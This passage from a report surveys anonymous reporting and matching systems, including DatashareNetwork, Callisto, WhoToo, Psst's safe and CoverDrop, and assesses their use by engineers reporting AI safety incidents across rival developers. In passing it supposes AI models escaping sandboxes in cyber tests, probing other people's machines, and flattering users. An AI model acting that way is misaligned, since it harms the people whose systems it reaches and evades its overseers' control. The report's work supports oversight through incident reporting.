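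With 400 incident labels, the attacker needs 40 queries. Every query goes to every owner, so 40 tokens reveal the labels on every member's incident records, whereas 40 runs of the pairwise matching described earlier revealed only one person's labels. If each member received ten tokens a month, one dishonest engineer would finish in four months.

Cutting the limit to one label per query raises the number to 400 and does little harm to a reporter who wants to ask about a single failure. But a company that could direct all 50 of its engineers would have 500 tokens a month, still enough to ask about every label. An issuer that colluded with an attacker could hand out unlimited tokens. Lueks and colleagues suggest having several issuers and requiring tokens from a minimum number of them. This would stop a single dishonest issuer, but it wouldn't stop a company from using its employees' tokens.

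Giving shorter answers would also slow the attacker down, though how much depends on whether the target is one record or all of them. In an ideal system that reveals only whether an owner has any matching record, an attacker who knows one label on a record can add a second label to the query, keep it if the answer is still yes, and repeat with each remaining label. Recovering the record this way takes at most 400 queries instead of 40. Recovering every record takes many more. Lueks and colleagues describe DatashareNetwork's protection against this as similar to that of an ideal system that reveals only the number of matches, but their formulas show a wide gap. Their attack on the ideal system takes on the order of *n* × *d* queries for *n* keywords and *d* documents, or 400,000 queries for 400 keywords and 1,000 documents. A better attack might need fewer, but it would have to cut the number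 by a factor of 10,000 to reach 40.

### Conversations among empty messages

To hide who is talking to whom, each member's software sends empty cover messages to every other member at random moments, four a day on average. When the searcher writes to an owner, her message waits in a queue and replaces the next cover message to that owner. The software encrypts every message and pads it to the same length.

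At four messages a day, a real message waits six hours on average. The random gaps between messages are exponentially distributed, so the remaining wait does not depend on when the last message went out, and 95% of waits are shorter than 18 hours, three times the average. With 1,000 members, each uses 16.5 MB a day. Raising the rate to 48 messages a day cuts the average wait to half an hour, but the server must store 390 GB for each seven-day period.

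Traffic rises steeply with membership because every member writes to every other member. If each sends every other member four messages a day, 1,000 members send 4 × 1,000 × 999, or about 4 million messages, and doubling the membership roughly quadruples that number. The server announces each new message to all members by sending the first two bytes of its mailbox address. Each member therefore receives about 8 MB of announcements a day, which is about half of their daily traffic. Lueks and colleagues consider the scheme reasonable for ICIJ's 250 members and pretty heavy beyond 2,000.

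A group of 300 engineers is well inside that range. By the same arithmetic, each would use a little over 3 MB a day at four daily messages, or about 37 MB at 48. An office computer could easily handle either amount, so the engineers could choose the higher rate, with its half-hour wait.

For larger groups, the designers propose bringing back private information retrieval to collect messages. Members would send messages to random mailboxes at a fixed rate, regardless of the group's size, and would fetch their own messages without revealing which mailbox they opened. At six messages an hour, each member of a 1,000-member group would use about 59 MB a day. Each retrieval would take the server 12 seconds of computation, and the designers estimate that a suitable server would cost about $1,300 a month. A member's messages to all recipients would share the fixed rate, whereas the first scheme allows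 a separate stream to each recipient.

### What the proofs cover

Under the MS-PSI theorem, a dishonest owner learns nothing about the names in a query, and a dishonest searcher learns nothing about an owner's documents except the answers for the names she submitted. In the proof, a simulator replaces the owner and gets its answers from an honest go-between that permits only a fixed number of questions. The simulation could fail only if the searcher tested one more name than she had asked the owner to scramble. The proof treats the hash functions as ideal and assumes that nobody can compute the scrambled value of that extra name, much as the proof for Chaum's blind signatures assumes that nobody can compute one extra signature.

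The theorem does not guarantee that an owner will answer truthfully. A dishonest owner could conceal a match, or claim all 400 labels and wait for reporters to write in.

The assumption also has to hold for as long as the secret matters, because any member can keep an owner's index and one reply from that owner. Someone who later became able to compute exponents, for instance with a quantum computer, could recover the owner's secret key from the reply and test all 400 labels against the old index without contacting anyone. Every member receives the indexes, so there would be many copies to find.

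A second theorem says that conversation messages are unobservable to whoever controls the server, even if that adversary can see through Tor and identify the member behind each connection. The theorem assumes that the adversary controls neither the sender nor the recipient, that mailbox addresses look random to outsiders, and that recipients' software collects real and empty messages alike. Queries lack this protection, because every member can see when one is posted, though not who posted it or what it asks. If a query appeared the morning after an incident at one developer, that developer's managers might reasonably suspect their own staff.

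Members depend on Tor to stay anonymous to the server and to one another. Lueks and colleagues prove only that if Tor hides senders and recipients from the server, their system does too, even when the server's operator colludes with some journalists. Tor does not protect against an observer who can watch traffic across the whole network. The journalists had said they worried about particular governments and companies rather than such an observer, and the designers planned to move later to Nym, a stronger network.

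### What an insider can still find out

Each owner's index is listed under a long-lasting pseudonym, and every reply is visibly linked to it. Lueks and colleagues considered removing the pseudonym but found that this would not help, because an attacker could include the same rare word in every query. Each owner's secret exponent would turn that word into the same number every time, so the attacker could use the number to recognize the owner. They accepted this linkability in return for speed.

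The engineers would be at more risk from this, because a pseudonym ties together all the incidents one person has recorded, just as linked reports do. Searching exposes the reporter somewhat less, because each query has a new key. But if her computer collects the replies to several queries in quick succession after being offline, owners who collude with the server's operator can infer that one person made all the queries. Lueks and colleagues regard this as harmless because nobody can read the queries. It would matter, though, to a reporter who followed up two of them with conversations, because the peers could then connect her two accounts.

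Some questions can be answered with a single query. Anyone who wants to know whether a colleague has the Snowden documents can search for "XKeyscore", the name of a surveillance programme that appears in them. Every useful search system allows such confirmation queries, because it has to reveal matches to return results. An employer that had seen a particular failure in only one of its teams could use one token to check whether anyone had recorded it under a pseudonym.

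An attacker can also learn a journalist's pseudonym by persuading them to add a document with a unique combination of words to their collection, then searching for those words. The attacker must still use queries to learn about the journalist's other documents, but will know whose they are. A fixed vocabulary would prevent an employer from planting an invented word, but not an unusual combination, since there are about 10.6 million ways to choose three labels out of 400. A manager could give one engineer a contrived test that produced three failures nobody had ever seen together, and later search for all three.

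Someone who already knows part of what a colleague has does not need to plant anything. An engineer's teammates and employer know which incidents the team worked on. Lueks and colleagues add that a correspondent can compare message times with the times when members were online, or study the writer's style. They consider these attacks inherent in any system that passes messages between people reasonably quickly.

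### Why nobody can unmask an abuser

The designers considered identity escrow as a safeguard against dishonest members. Each anonymous token would contain its holder's name in encrypted form, and a designated authority could decrypt the name if the holder misused the system. They agreed with ICIJ to leave it out because it could too easily be used to identify honest journalists.

ICIJ made this decision because it did not want anyone to have a reason to threaten it. Whoever held the key could reveal who made any query, and a court or a criminal group could demand that they do so. Splitting the key among several holders would help only if they would resist the same pressure. If the six developers held one share each, the employers a reporter was hiding from would be the ones able to unmask the reporter.

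Without such a key, a member who searches for colleagues' secrets loses only tokens. The token limit has to contain the damage, and it also inconveniences honest members in the middle of a large investigation. ICIJ can give extra tokens to a journalist who explains why they need them, but it then learns who is unusually active, although not what they are searching for. This exception would be riskier among engineers, since requesting more tokens in the week of an incident would draw attention to the requester.

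The refusal also protects people who do harm, such as an engineer who passes stolen designs to a competitor. ICIJ could accept that more easily than six competing companies could, because its members join to share documents.

### From prototype to beta test

When they published in 2020, Lueks and colleagues had programmed the search and the tokens but not the messaging, which they said relied on standard components. They therefore measured the search times but only calculated the traffic and waiting times for conversations. ICIJ announced in *‘Trust and technology’ at heart of latest collaborative journalism tool* (2020) that a trial would probably follow in 2021.

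The team also tested whether journalists would accept the restrictions. At the Real World Crypto conference in 2023, Lueks and colleagues described a study in which more than 30 journalists searched for information in a fictional investigation built from public leaks. In one task, participants had heard rumours about how Verizon avoided taxes and had to find out which simulated colleague knew more. They tried both the private search and a conventional search engine with more functions but less privacy, and they preferred the private one. The simulation showed them what an adversary looking over a colleague's shoulder would see in each case. This made the risk easy to understand, but it probably also made participants more willing to give up convenience than they would be when working to a deadline.

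According to the same talk, the developers had to connect the token server to ICIJ's existing login system when they deployed the network. They had designed it for thousands of journalists but were starting with tens, and planned to reach about 300. They advised others to keep things simple.

DatashareNetwork is best regarded as a system that reached beta testing with a small group, since no announcement of a full launch has come to light. A listing for Lueks and colleagues' project in the showcase of EPFL's Center for Digital Trust, last edited in March 2023, marks the centre's own support for the software as "inactive" but does not cover ICIJ's work. In October of that year, the lead designer, Edalatnejadkhamene (2023), wrote in *Bridging the gap between theoretical and practical privacy technologies for at-risk populations* that the software was in beta testing and that ICIJ would soon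 deploy it fully. However, Ecosyste.ms' *datashare network core library*, an index entry from about 2024, records the last change to the core code as January 2023, and both this entry and PyPI's *Datashare Network Server* describe the software as a work in progress.

Starting small is a particular handicap for such a system because a search among 30 members covers few documents. Others then have little reason to join, and the anonymity set stays small. ICIJ could begin with journalists who had already worked together on large leaks and had some reason to trust one another, whereas engineers at rival AI developers would start as strangers.

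## Reports that stay encrypted until a second one matches: Callisto and the Psst safe

A journalist who searches DatashareNetwork has to make the first move, as would an engineer searching a similar network for other people's incidents. An escrow suits people who are afraid to go first, because nobody can decrypt a report until a second one on the same subject arrives. Callisto, a US nonprofit, designed such a system for victims of sexual assault. Psst, a newer nonprofit, runs a simpler one for technology and government workers, including people at AI companies. Both send matched reports to lawyers, whereas the person reporting an incident at one of the six developers wants to reach a peer.

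### Why victims wait for one another

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that repeat offenders commit 90% of sexual assaults at US colleges, while fewer than 10% of victims report them. Callisto surveyed more than 200 survivors, and most thought reporting was not worth it unless they knew that the same person had harmed somebody else. The first victim to report faces disbelief and retaliation alone, so each has a reason to wait for another to report first.

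An earlier version of Callisto ran at 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, according to *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2020). Students had to trust the organisation itself to keep their reports sealed. Those who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. People who look up a reporting website are probably more willing to report anyway, so the escrow may be only partly responsible for these results.

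### Two points on a line

The 2018 design uses secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method splits a secret into shares so that anyone with a set number of them can recover the secret, but a single share reveals nothing about it. When two shares are enough, each share is a point on a straight line, and the secret is the height at which that line crosses the vertical axis.

Suppose the secret is 5, the line is y = 5 + 3x, and the arithmetic is modulo 17. At x = 2, y is 11. At x = 7, y is 26, which is 9 modulo 17. The shares are therefore (2, 11) and (7, 9). Someone who has both shares can calculate the slope. From the first share to the second, x changes by 5 and y changes by 9 − 11 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. The slope is therefore 3, because 5 × 3 = 15. The secret is the value of y at x = 0, which is 11 − (2 × 3) = 5.

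Somebody who has only the point (2, 11) can't rule out any of the 17 possible secrets, however much they compute, because each secret fits the point with some slope. For example, 7 fits with a slope of 2, and 9 fits with a slope of 1.

Two victims who have never met must pick points on the same line, so Callisto's software computes the line from the identity of the person they accuse.

1. The user enters an identifier for that person, such as a phone number or the address of a social media page. The user's browser puts it through an OPRF, the keyed scrambling used in private matching, so the servers that hold the key do not see it.
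2. From the scrambled result, the browser computes three numbers: a slope, a secret key and a matching tag. The slope and the key define the line. Anyone else who names the same person gets the same three numbers.
3. The browser uses a hash of the user's account number as x and works out y. Each account gets its own point.
4. The browser encrypts the report under a fresh random key and encrypts that random key under the line's secret key. It then seals the result and the point inside another layer of encryption that only a lawyer can open.
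5. The database stores the package beside its matching tag. When two packages have the same tag, the database alerts Callisto's director of legal counselling, who assigns each user a lawyer. The lawyers open the outer layers, find two points, calculate the secret key and read the reports.

Filing twice from one account produces the same point twice, which is no better than filing once. Users can change a report later with a personal key, which they write down as a string of random words.

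Engineers could put an incident label where Callisto's users put a name. Two people at different developers who filed under "sandbox escape in a cyber test" would get two points on the same line. But labels are less exact than phone numbers, and one label could cover both a software flaw and a wrong network setting. Arun and colleagues warn that an ambiguous matching rule can open reports too early.

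A single point does not have perfect secrecy in Callisto, because the line is not random. Any user can query the key servers about a name and compute that name's whole line, including the secret key, without a second report. The lawyers' layer of encryption still prevents that user from reading the report. But a lawyer who also had a user account and a copy of the database could open a lone report by guessing whom it accused. With incident labels instead of names, this would take at most 400 guesses. Rajan and colleagues split the OPRF key between two servers with different administrators and limit the rate of queries, which would slow the guessing but not prevent it.

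### Keys that the staff do not hold

Callisto's designers planned for subpoenas as well as hackers. Rajan and colleagues explain that if a court demands encrypted data and any employee has the key, the organisation must make that employee decrypt it. So outside lawyers, rather than employees, hold the keys to the parts of a report that identify the user or the accused person. Because users send their reports to get legal advice, the reports fall under attorney-client privilege, which generally keeps such communications out of court. The director, a Callisto employee, can decrypt only the user's state of residence, the type of misconduct and the accused person's industry, and only after a match.

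NASA protects a pilot by destroying the name after reading it. Callisto's operator can never read the names in a report, so a court could never order it to do so.

Callisto can decrypt users' email addresses, because it needs them to send invitations and password resets. The design therefore tries to hide which account belongs to which address. Callisto stores a hash of each address combined with a four-digit PIN, and Rajan and colleagues conclude that it could give no relevant answer to a subpoena about a particular person's activity. That seems too optimistic. There are only 10,000 PINs, so somebody who knew the address and had the database could try them all, even though the design uses a slow hash function to make each attempt take longer.

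### Attacks and stronger designs

*Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) describes three ways to attack Callisto. A user who colludes with the database's operator can get the matching tag for any name and count how many reports carry it. If reports were matched by incident label, the pair could get the tags for all 400 labels and identify the incident behind every report in the database. Users also log in to the key servers, which therefore have a record of when each user files. An employer who saw that record would learn which engineer had filed something the morning after an incident. Finally, nothing ties a report to a real person, so a dishonest user can invent a second accuser, or use somebody else's identity, to open a genuine report before a real second one matches it.

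The WhoToo protocol also protects the accused, whose name stays hidden until enough people have reported them. Users sign their reports with group signatures, which let anyone check that the signer is a registered member but let only a designated authority identify which one. WhoToo divides this authority among several servers, so that more than a set number of them must cooperate to trace a signature or decrypt a name.

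The servers count accusations with an encrypted polynomial. Suppose two people have accused person 4 and one has accused person 9. The polynomial is (x − 4)²(x − 9). Its derivative is zero at 4 and 25 at 9, so the servers can tell that person 4 has at least two accusers and person 9 does not. They run this test on encrypted numbers and learn only whether the latest accusation brings the accused person to the required total. Until then, they see only how many accusations the whole system has received.

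WhoToo makes reports traceable to deter people from filing false ones to find out whether a real one exists, which encryption cannot prevent. If three reports open a case, a guilty man can accuse himself twice under false names and see whether a lawyer calls. If the lawyer does, he knows that someone else has reported him. If reporters must register, he would need two friends to file for him, and the lawyer would learn their names. A manager could probe an incident escrow in the same way, by filing under the label of a failure that only one of the company's teams had seen, to find out whether anyone on that team had reported it.

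Arun and colleagues let each user choose how many matching reports, including their own, must open together. An engineer accusing a powerful employer might reasonably want more than one other report to open with theirs. Suppose three people have filed matching reports and chose 2, 3 and 5, so none of the reports opens yet. If a fourth person files a matching report and chooses 3, the reports of those who chose 2, 3 and 3 open together, and the report of the person who chose 5 stays sealed.

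This flexibility gives an attacker a new way to probe for genuine reports. The attacker could file a fake report that asks for 100 matches, confident that it would never open, and have a corrupt server compare it with everyone else's. To prevent this, the servers compare only reports that are waiting for the same number of further matches. The attacker can then detect a genuine report only if it would open together with the fake one, which would expose the attacker's name.

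Reports stay secret only if dishonest operators are a minority of those running the servers, so Arun and colleagues recommend choosing independent organisations in different countries. They also recommend that people register before they have anything to report, for example when they join a company, and that the servers file dummy reports at random times. Any single operator can halt the system by refusing to cooperate, though the others can identify which one did.

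Rajan and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this scheme, arguing that people find it hard to trust a collective because nobody in it is clearly accountable, and that an authority that registers users knows who is likely to report. Registering every employee would largely answer the second objection. The first is harder to settle with a proof, since a frightened engineer may well prefer to trust one named law firm rather than a majority of seven organisations.

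Koti, Kukkala and Patra, in *You Share Because We Care* (2022), report attacks on Arun and colleagues' scheme that exploit its servers' knowledge of the totals users choose and of some matches between sealed reports. They also criticise Callisto's invitation system, which they say lets Callisto track its users. Their replacement scheme keeps the totals secret and stops one person from filing the same report twice.

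| Design | When reports open | What its secrecy assumes | What operators can see earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callisto | Two reports name the same person | Servers, lawyers and users do not pool what they have | Which reports match, and when each user files |
| WhoToo | A total fixed for everyone | No more than a set number of servers are corrupt, and registration is honest | The number of accusations received |
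| Secure Allegation Escrows | A total each user chooses | A minority of servers at most are corrupt, and users hide their network addresses | Chosen totals and some matches |
| Koti and colleagues | A total each user chooses in secret | Servers do not collude beyond the limit of the underlying protocol | Designed to hide totals and early matches |

The stronger privacy requires more computation and network traffic. WhoToo and the scheme by Koti and colleagues check each new report against all earlier ones, so Arun and colleagues accepted some leakage in return for speed. Registering one user in Koti and colleagues' system takes three servers about 12 seconds and 0.39 gigabytes of traffic. Six developers with 300 engineers and three reports a month could handle this load.

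After a match, WhoToo and both later schemes give the reporters' real names to a lawyer or another authority, and they rely on this to deter false reports. A victim preparing a joint complaint would eventually have to be named to somebody anyway. Disclosure is more of a problem for the engineer, who wants to stay anonymous even after a match.

### Psst: a safe that lawyers search by hand

Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer, helped found Psst in 2024 after seeing insiders fail to find one another. In CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025), she described three people at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or campaign group, and the story never came out.

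Psst opened its online safe on 20 January 2025. Users can ask for a lawyer at once, keep their deposit sealed until a similar one arrives, or store it privately with a date stamp. TIME reported at the launch that users chose their industry, employer and subject from drop-down lists, and that Psst's lawyers then compared those choices.

Gibson has said that she modelled the safe loosely on Callisto, but the safe doesn't use cryptography to keep reports unreadable until they match, as Callisto does. Psst explains in its website FAQ that company names and areas of work stay unencrypted for its legal team, which also has the key that decrypts deposits. A lawyer could therefore read a deposit before any match. Depositors rely on Psst's promise not to do so and on legal privilege. To secure that privilege, Psst requires anyone who wants to be contacted to confirm that they are seeking legal advice.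 As TIME pointed out, an adversary could sue for the key, and privilege protects people only from those who respect the law.

Psst received about 100 requests for help in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of the safe, Gibson told GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. The matching had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled a colleague's, but most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The results that Psst has made public also came largely from its lawyers' work. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, got advice and an employment lawyer for his suit against Meta. A group of former Microsoft employees, one of Psst's first cases, disclosed that Microsoft was pitching AI to oil producers.

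Psst has been slower to automate matching than it hoped. Manifund's *Re-inventing Whistleblowing as Collective Action*, a funding appeal, scheduled a second version for early 2025, with better authentication and a language model to find patterns. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, found in August that Psst's five employees were still doing the matching while it developed an algorithm. In December 2025 the Psst safe's instructions still described manual matching and said the next version would automate it. By June 2026 Psst was advertising for a freelance engineer to build that version in about three months, using secure enclaves. The safe offered depositors the same three choices in August 2026, and no launch of automatic matching has come to light.

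Lawyers can easily sort 55 deposits by hand, so automation would save little work. Its value would be that the lawyers couldn't see unmatched deposits. Gibson told TIME that she wanted "to remove me from the process so that even I don't see it".

### Proving employment from existing records

The planned version draws on prototypes that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built with Psst over four months in 2025. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer there, describes three ways for people to prove where they work without asking their employer for a credential.

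One method uses network addresses. Large companies own known blocks of them, so a visitor's address can reveal that they are connecting from inside a particular company. The prototype disguises the connection as a visit to an ordinary website, then gives the visitor a signed token showing that an anonymous user was recently on that company's network. Small companies often have no such block, and visitors and contractors may use the same network as staff. The method also conflicts with Psst's advice never to visit the safe from a work device or network. The disguise hides the destination from the network, but monitoring software on a work laptop could still record it.

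A browser extension offers another route when a site such as LinkedIn has already checked that a user controls a work email address. The extension produces a cryptographic proof of what the site sent to the user's browser, with the name and full address blacked out. Former employees can use this too, if they verified the address before they left.

The last method relies on the signature that a company's mail server attaches to outgoing email. The prototype generates a random shopping list, which the user sends from their work account to their personal one and then uploads. The signature shows that the email came from the company, and the list shows that this user sent it, since nobody else knew what it would contain. But the signed part of an email includes the sender's address, so a server that receives the whole message can identify the sender. The company's mail system may also keep a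 copy of the list. A court that obtained records from both the server and the mail system could match them.

With these proofs, an employer could neither refuse to enrol someone nor give them a specially marked credential, as it could with anonymous credentials. But the six developers need more than proof of a company email address, because a receptionist has the same kind of address as a safety engineer. And if the server that checks the proofs keeps a record of them, it would hold a list of names, just as a credential issuer could.

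### The Rendezvous Protocol

The lab's other main prototype, the Rendezvous Protocol, would replace the lawyers' search. The depositor's device encrypts a report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. When enough matching reports have arrived, each server sends its fragments to the recipient, who needs only a quorum of a report's fragments to rebuild and decrypt it. A single broken or dishonest server therefore cannot block a disclosure or release a report, and the recipient can identify a server that sends a forged fragment.

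Callisto and the Rendezvous Protocol both use secret sharing, but differently. In Callisto's design, each user holds one share of the secret, so it can't be recovered until a second user supplies the other. Under the Rendezvous Protocol, one user's report already produces all the shares it needs, and the servers control when they are released. A quorum of servers could therefore agree to give the recipient a lone report on request. If the servers colluded without the recipient, they would get only the encrypted version.

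The servers need a way to recognise a match, and Trapp writes that a server can use the depositor's proof of employment to file a report under a category such as "Company Y, Fraud". By that account, the servers can read the company and the subject, but not the report. Trapp also writes that outsiders cannot tell whether one person or many have raised an issue, but a server's operator would apparently know, before any second report arrived, that somebody at Company Y had reported fraud, and on which day.

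That could be enough to identify the reporter. If an operator mentioned the entry "Developer C, sandbox escape in a cyber test" to a friend at Developer C, the manager of its cyber tests might have only a handful of people to question, even though the report was still encrypted. Hashing the categories would not help, because with six developers and 400 labels an operator would have only 2,400 combinations to try. An OPRF would hide the categories from an operator acting alone, but a member could still help the operator guess them, as in the attack on Callisto. The lab proposes running the protocol inside secure enclaves, which would hide the categories from operators as long as the chips remained secure.

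### Why matches would be rare

Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* defines a match as two reports with the same company and the same type of issue, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". The reporter needs a rule that matches reports across companies, because the peer works at a different one. Narrow categories also make matches rare when there are few reports. Suppose engineers at the six developers file three reports a month, or 36 in the first year, spread evenly over the categories.

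| What has to match | Possible categories | Expected matching pairs in a year | Chance that a given report has a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and label | 2,400 | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| Label only | 400 | 1.6 | 8% |
| One of 20 broad types | 20 | 32 | 83% |

The 36 reports make 630 possible pairs, and dividing 630 by the number of categories gives the expected number of matches. Requiring a label to appear on three reports instead of two would cut the expected number of matching groups in the first year from 1.6 to about 0.04. About one in six label matches would join two people at the same developer.

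Real reports would cluster, producing more matches. If ten common labels accounted for half of all reports, with the rest spread evenly over the other 390, the expected number of pairs would rise from 1.6 to about 16, nearly all of them involving the common failures. An engineer reporting a rarer failure, who probably has the most to gain from a peer, would still have only about a 4% chance of a match in the first year.

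Broad types produce many matches, but a type such as "AI safety" would pair a report of a sandbox escape with one about a model that flattered its users. Somebody would then have to read both reports to see whether they had anything in common, as Psst's lawyers already do.

An escrow can also match a reporter only with other people who file. A peer who has already fixed the failure has no grievance and little reason to file. If three peers have seen the failure and each has a one in ten chance of filing, the reporter has a 27% chance of matching with at least one of them. A search of lists that engineers already keep, as on the journalists' network, could find all three.

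### Reaching a lawyer or reaching a peer

Callisto's lawyers may introduce matched users to each other if they think it appropriate. Psst keeps depositors apart, and they may never learn whom they matched with. Having a lawyer handle the match suits people deciding whether to make a complaint, because a lawyer can tell them what the law protects, spot a false match and slow down a client who is about to take an unnecessary risk. But few lawyers could tell someone reporting an AI safety incident what stopped another company's model from leaving its sandbox.

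The six developers could change the design so that a match let each engineer read the other's report. Each report would give a one-time mailbox address instead of a name. A dishonest member could then file a decoy under every label. Each decoy would open the first genuine report filed under its label, and could open later ones while it stayed in the database. If each member could file ten reports a month, a company that directed 50 engineers could cover all 400 labels in the first month. WhoToo deters such probing by naming everyone involved after a match, but that would also name the genuine reporter.

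A lawyer or other reviewer could read matched reports and discard the decoys before introducing anyone. Reporters would then have to trust an operator again, though one who saw only matched reports. But if there were decoys under every label, every genuine report would match and reach the reviewer.

Legal privilege covers what people tell a lawyer to get legal advice, so it would not extend to the technical discussion that followed with a rival's engineer. The reporter might still want to see a lawyer beforehand to learn which details the company could treat as trade secrets. Psst aims to arrange a first meeting within five days of a request, and gives a Signal contact for anything more urgent. Five days may be acceptable for an engineer considering a complaint, but it is too long when the engineer's model is still probing other people's machines.

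## Hiding that a report was sent: CoverDrop and the limits of anonymous messaging

Encryption does not hide that somebody sent a message, and that fact alone can lead an investigator to the sender. On the morning of 16 December 2013, Harvard's police, two university officials and the president of the student newspaper received identical bomb threats by email, according to *Harvard Student Charged With Making Hoax Bomb Threat* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts). In an affidavit reproduced in *Harvard Sophomore Charged in Bomb Threat* (Fandos, 2013), the FBI explained how agents found the sender. He had used a service that creates temporary email addresses, and had reached it through Tor.

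Harvard's wireless network records showed that a student had connected to Tor in the hours before the emails arrived, which identified him as a suspect without anyone having to break Tor. Agents questioned him that evening, and he admitted sending the threats to avoid an exam. The records did not prove he sent the emails, since somebody else could have used Tor that morning. But few people on a campus network use Tor, so the investigators had very few people to question.

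An engineer who opened Tor at the office on the day of an incident would stand out in the same way.

### What Tor hides and what a mix adds

Tor passes traffic through three relays, most of them run by volunteers. The user's software wraps the data in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. The first relay can read the user's address but not the destination, and the last can read the destination but not the user's address. Someone monitoring the local network can see only that the user has connected to Tor, but at Harvard in 2013 that was enough to lead investigators to a student who had emailed bomb threats.

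Tor forwards data immediately so that people can browse the web with it. Somebody who can watch both ends of a connection can therefore match the traffic. If a laptop sends a burst of 40 packets and a server receives a similar burst a second later, the two bursts probably belong to the same connection. *Progressive Pruning* (2024), one of many studies of such attacks, traces the methods from simple packet counting to deep learning.

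A mix makes this matching harder by delaying messages. Chaum, who also invented blind signatures, proposed it in 1981. The mix collects messages of equal size, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in random order. If ten people each send one message, an observer who sees all the messages enter and leave has a one in ten chance of matching a given sender to the right outgoing message.

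The mix needs enough traffic to fill its batches. *Quantifying Mix Network Privacy Erosion with Generative Models* (2025) notes that privacy would be much stronger if every user appeared equally in every batch, but that requiring this would make these mixes impractical. At three reports a month, a mix that waited for ten real reports would hold the first for about three months. Empty messages can fill the batches sooner, and if everyone sends them all the time, they also hide who is using the system.

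### CoverDrop

Researchers at the University of Cambridge designed CoverDrop to hide newspaper sources among ordinary readers. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a leak that must have come from one of 67 civil servants. A security service could check which of them had downloaded Tor and used SecureDrop, which many newspapers use to receive documents. If the source had used CoverDrop instead, the service would see only which of them read the news on a phone.

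The Guardian first deployed CoverDrop in its app in April 2025, and the University of Cambridge announced the launch in June. Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *CoverDrop White Paper*, describe how it works:

1. The first time anyone opens the app, it creates a locked file of fixed size and a queue of eight encrypted messages. For most readers, the file stays empty and the messages are meaningless.
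2. A source opens the messaging section, memorises a passphrase and writes a short text. The app compresses the text, pads it to a fixed size and encrypts it for the chosen journalist. It then adds a second layer of encryption for the CoverNode, a mix on the Guardian's premises.
3. The real message replaces the first empty one in the queue.
4. After the source leaves the app, the phone waits a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in the queue. Every other reader's phone does the same.
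5. The CoverNode removes the outer layer from each message and discards the empty ones. It shuffles the real messages, adds dummies to reach a fixed number and publishes the batch.
6. The journalist's software downloads the whole batch and tries its key on every message. Only those meant for that journalist open.

Replies follow the same route in reverse, and every reader's app downloads them. Each message can hold 512 bytes after compression, usually enough for more than 800 characters, and cannot include attachments. Messages take up to an hour to arrive, according to *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* (Tobitt, 2026). The app downloads replies at most once every 24 hours, so a source may wait until the next day to see one.

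In the original design, each phone sent a message every hour. Hugenroth and colleagues dropped this because phones restrict what apps can do in the background. A phone now sends messages only after its owner has used the app. Under the published design, an unopened app therefore adds no cover, although the Guardian's Luke Hoyland told Tobitt that people could help protect sources just by downloading it.

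The Guardian reported a million daily users in September 2025. If each opened the app twice a day, as Hugenroth and colleagues assume in an illustrative calculation, about 83,000 visits would end in an average hour. A source would hide among roughly that many people, and fewer at night. In the same illustration, the CoverNode waits for at least 100,000 messages before publishing, so publishing would take longer on a quiet night.

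### Seized phones and flooded mixes

CoverDrop also protects sources whose phones are seized. Every user's phone has the same kind of locked file, whether or not it contains messages. On phones with a suitable security chip, the passphrase is three words from a list of 7,776, and each guess takes about a second, so trying every combination would take about 14,000 years. Somebody who copied the phone twice could still compare the copies and see that the file had changed. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that owners will notice the first seizure and reset the phone.

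The CoverNode is a more serious risk because it can distinguish real messages from empty ones. Anyone with its keys and a record of network traffic could identify the sources, but not read their messages. Readers therefore have to trust the Guardian. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues proposed chaining mixes at different newspapers, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them, but the Guardian's version doesn't do this. If one of the six AI developers ran a single mix for the whole group, that developer could identify reporters at the other five.

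An attacker can also flood a mix with their own messages, so that only one message in the batch comes from somebody else. CoverDrop adds fresh encryption to messages on their way to journalists so that attackers cannot recognise their own. Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest limiting how many messages each network address can send. For that limit to work, the newspaper should generally block connections through Tor.

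| System | What the local network sees | Who can still identify the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Tor | A connection to Tor | Somebody who watches both ends and matches the timing |
| Mix without cover traffic | A message going into the mix | The mix's operator, or an observer if few people are sending |
| CoverDrop | Ordinary use of a news app | Somebody who has the CoverNode's keys and network records |

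### What the audit covered and how sources use it

The security firm 7ASecurity spent 44 working days testing CoverDrop in early 2024. It found seven medium-severity flaws and none more severe, and the developers fixed all seven, according to Open Technology Fund's *About CoverDrop*. One version of the app, for example, left the user's passphrase in the phone's memory. The auditors tested reference apps rather than the Guardian's own. The journalists' software was not ready either, so they tested a temporary setup that used Signal. No later audit has come to light, so the public evidence does not cover everything that sources now rely on.

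Hoyland told Tobitt in March 2026 that the tips were "orders of magnitude better" than those from the Guardian's other channels and had led to front-page stories. The newspaper would not name the stories, in case that helped someone identify a source, so outsiders can't check the claim. No other newsroom was believed to have adopted the system.

Hoyland also thought it likely that many people were downloading the app specifically to contact the paper, which weakens their cover. If one of 67 civil servants installs the Guardian's app the day before a leak, an investigator has much the same clue as at Harvard. The cover works best for people who already read the Guardian on their phones. Six AI developers have no comparable app, so they would have to enrol every eligible engineer in advance and have everyone's software send messages from the first day.

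### Strong anonymity, low delay, little traffic: choose two

CoverDrop delays messages and sends many empty ones. Das, Meiser and colleagues prove in *Anonymity Trilemma* (2017, published at a conference in 2018) that a system cannot have strong anonymity while keeping both delay and extra traffic low. Strong anonymity here means that somebody watching the whole network can do only negligibly better than guessing.

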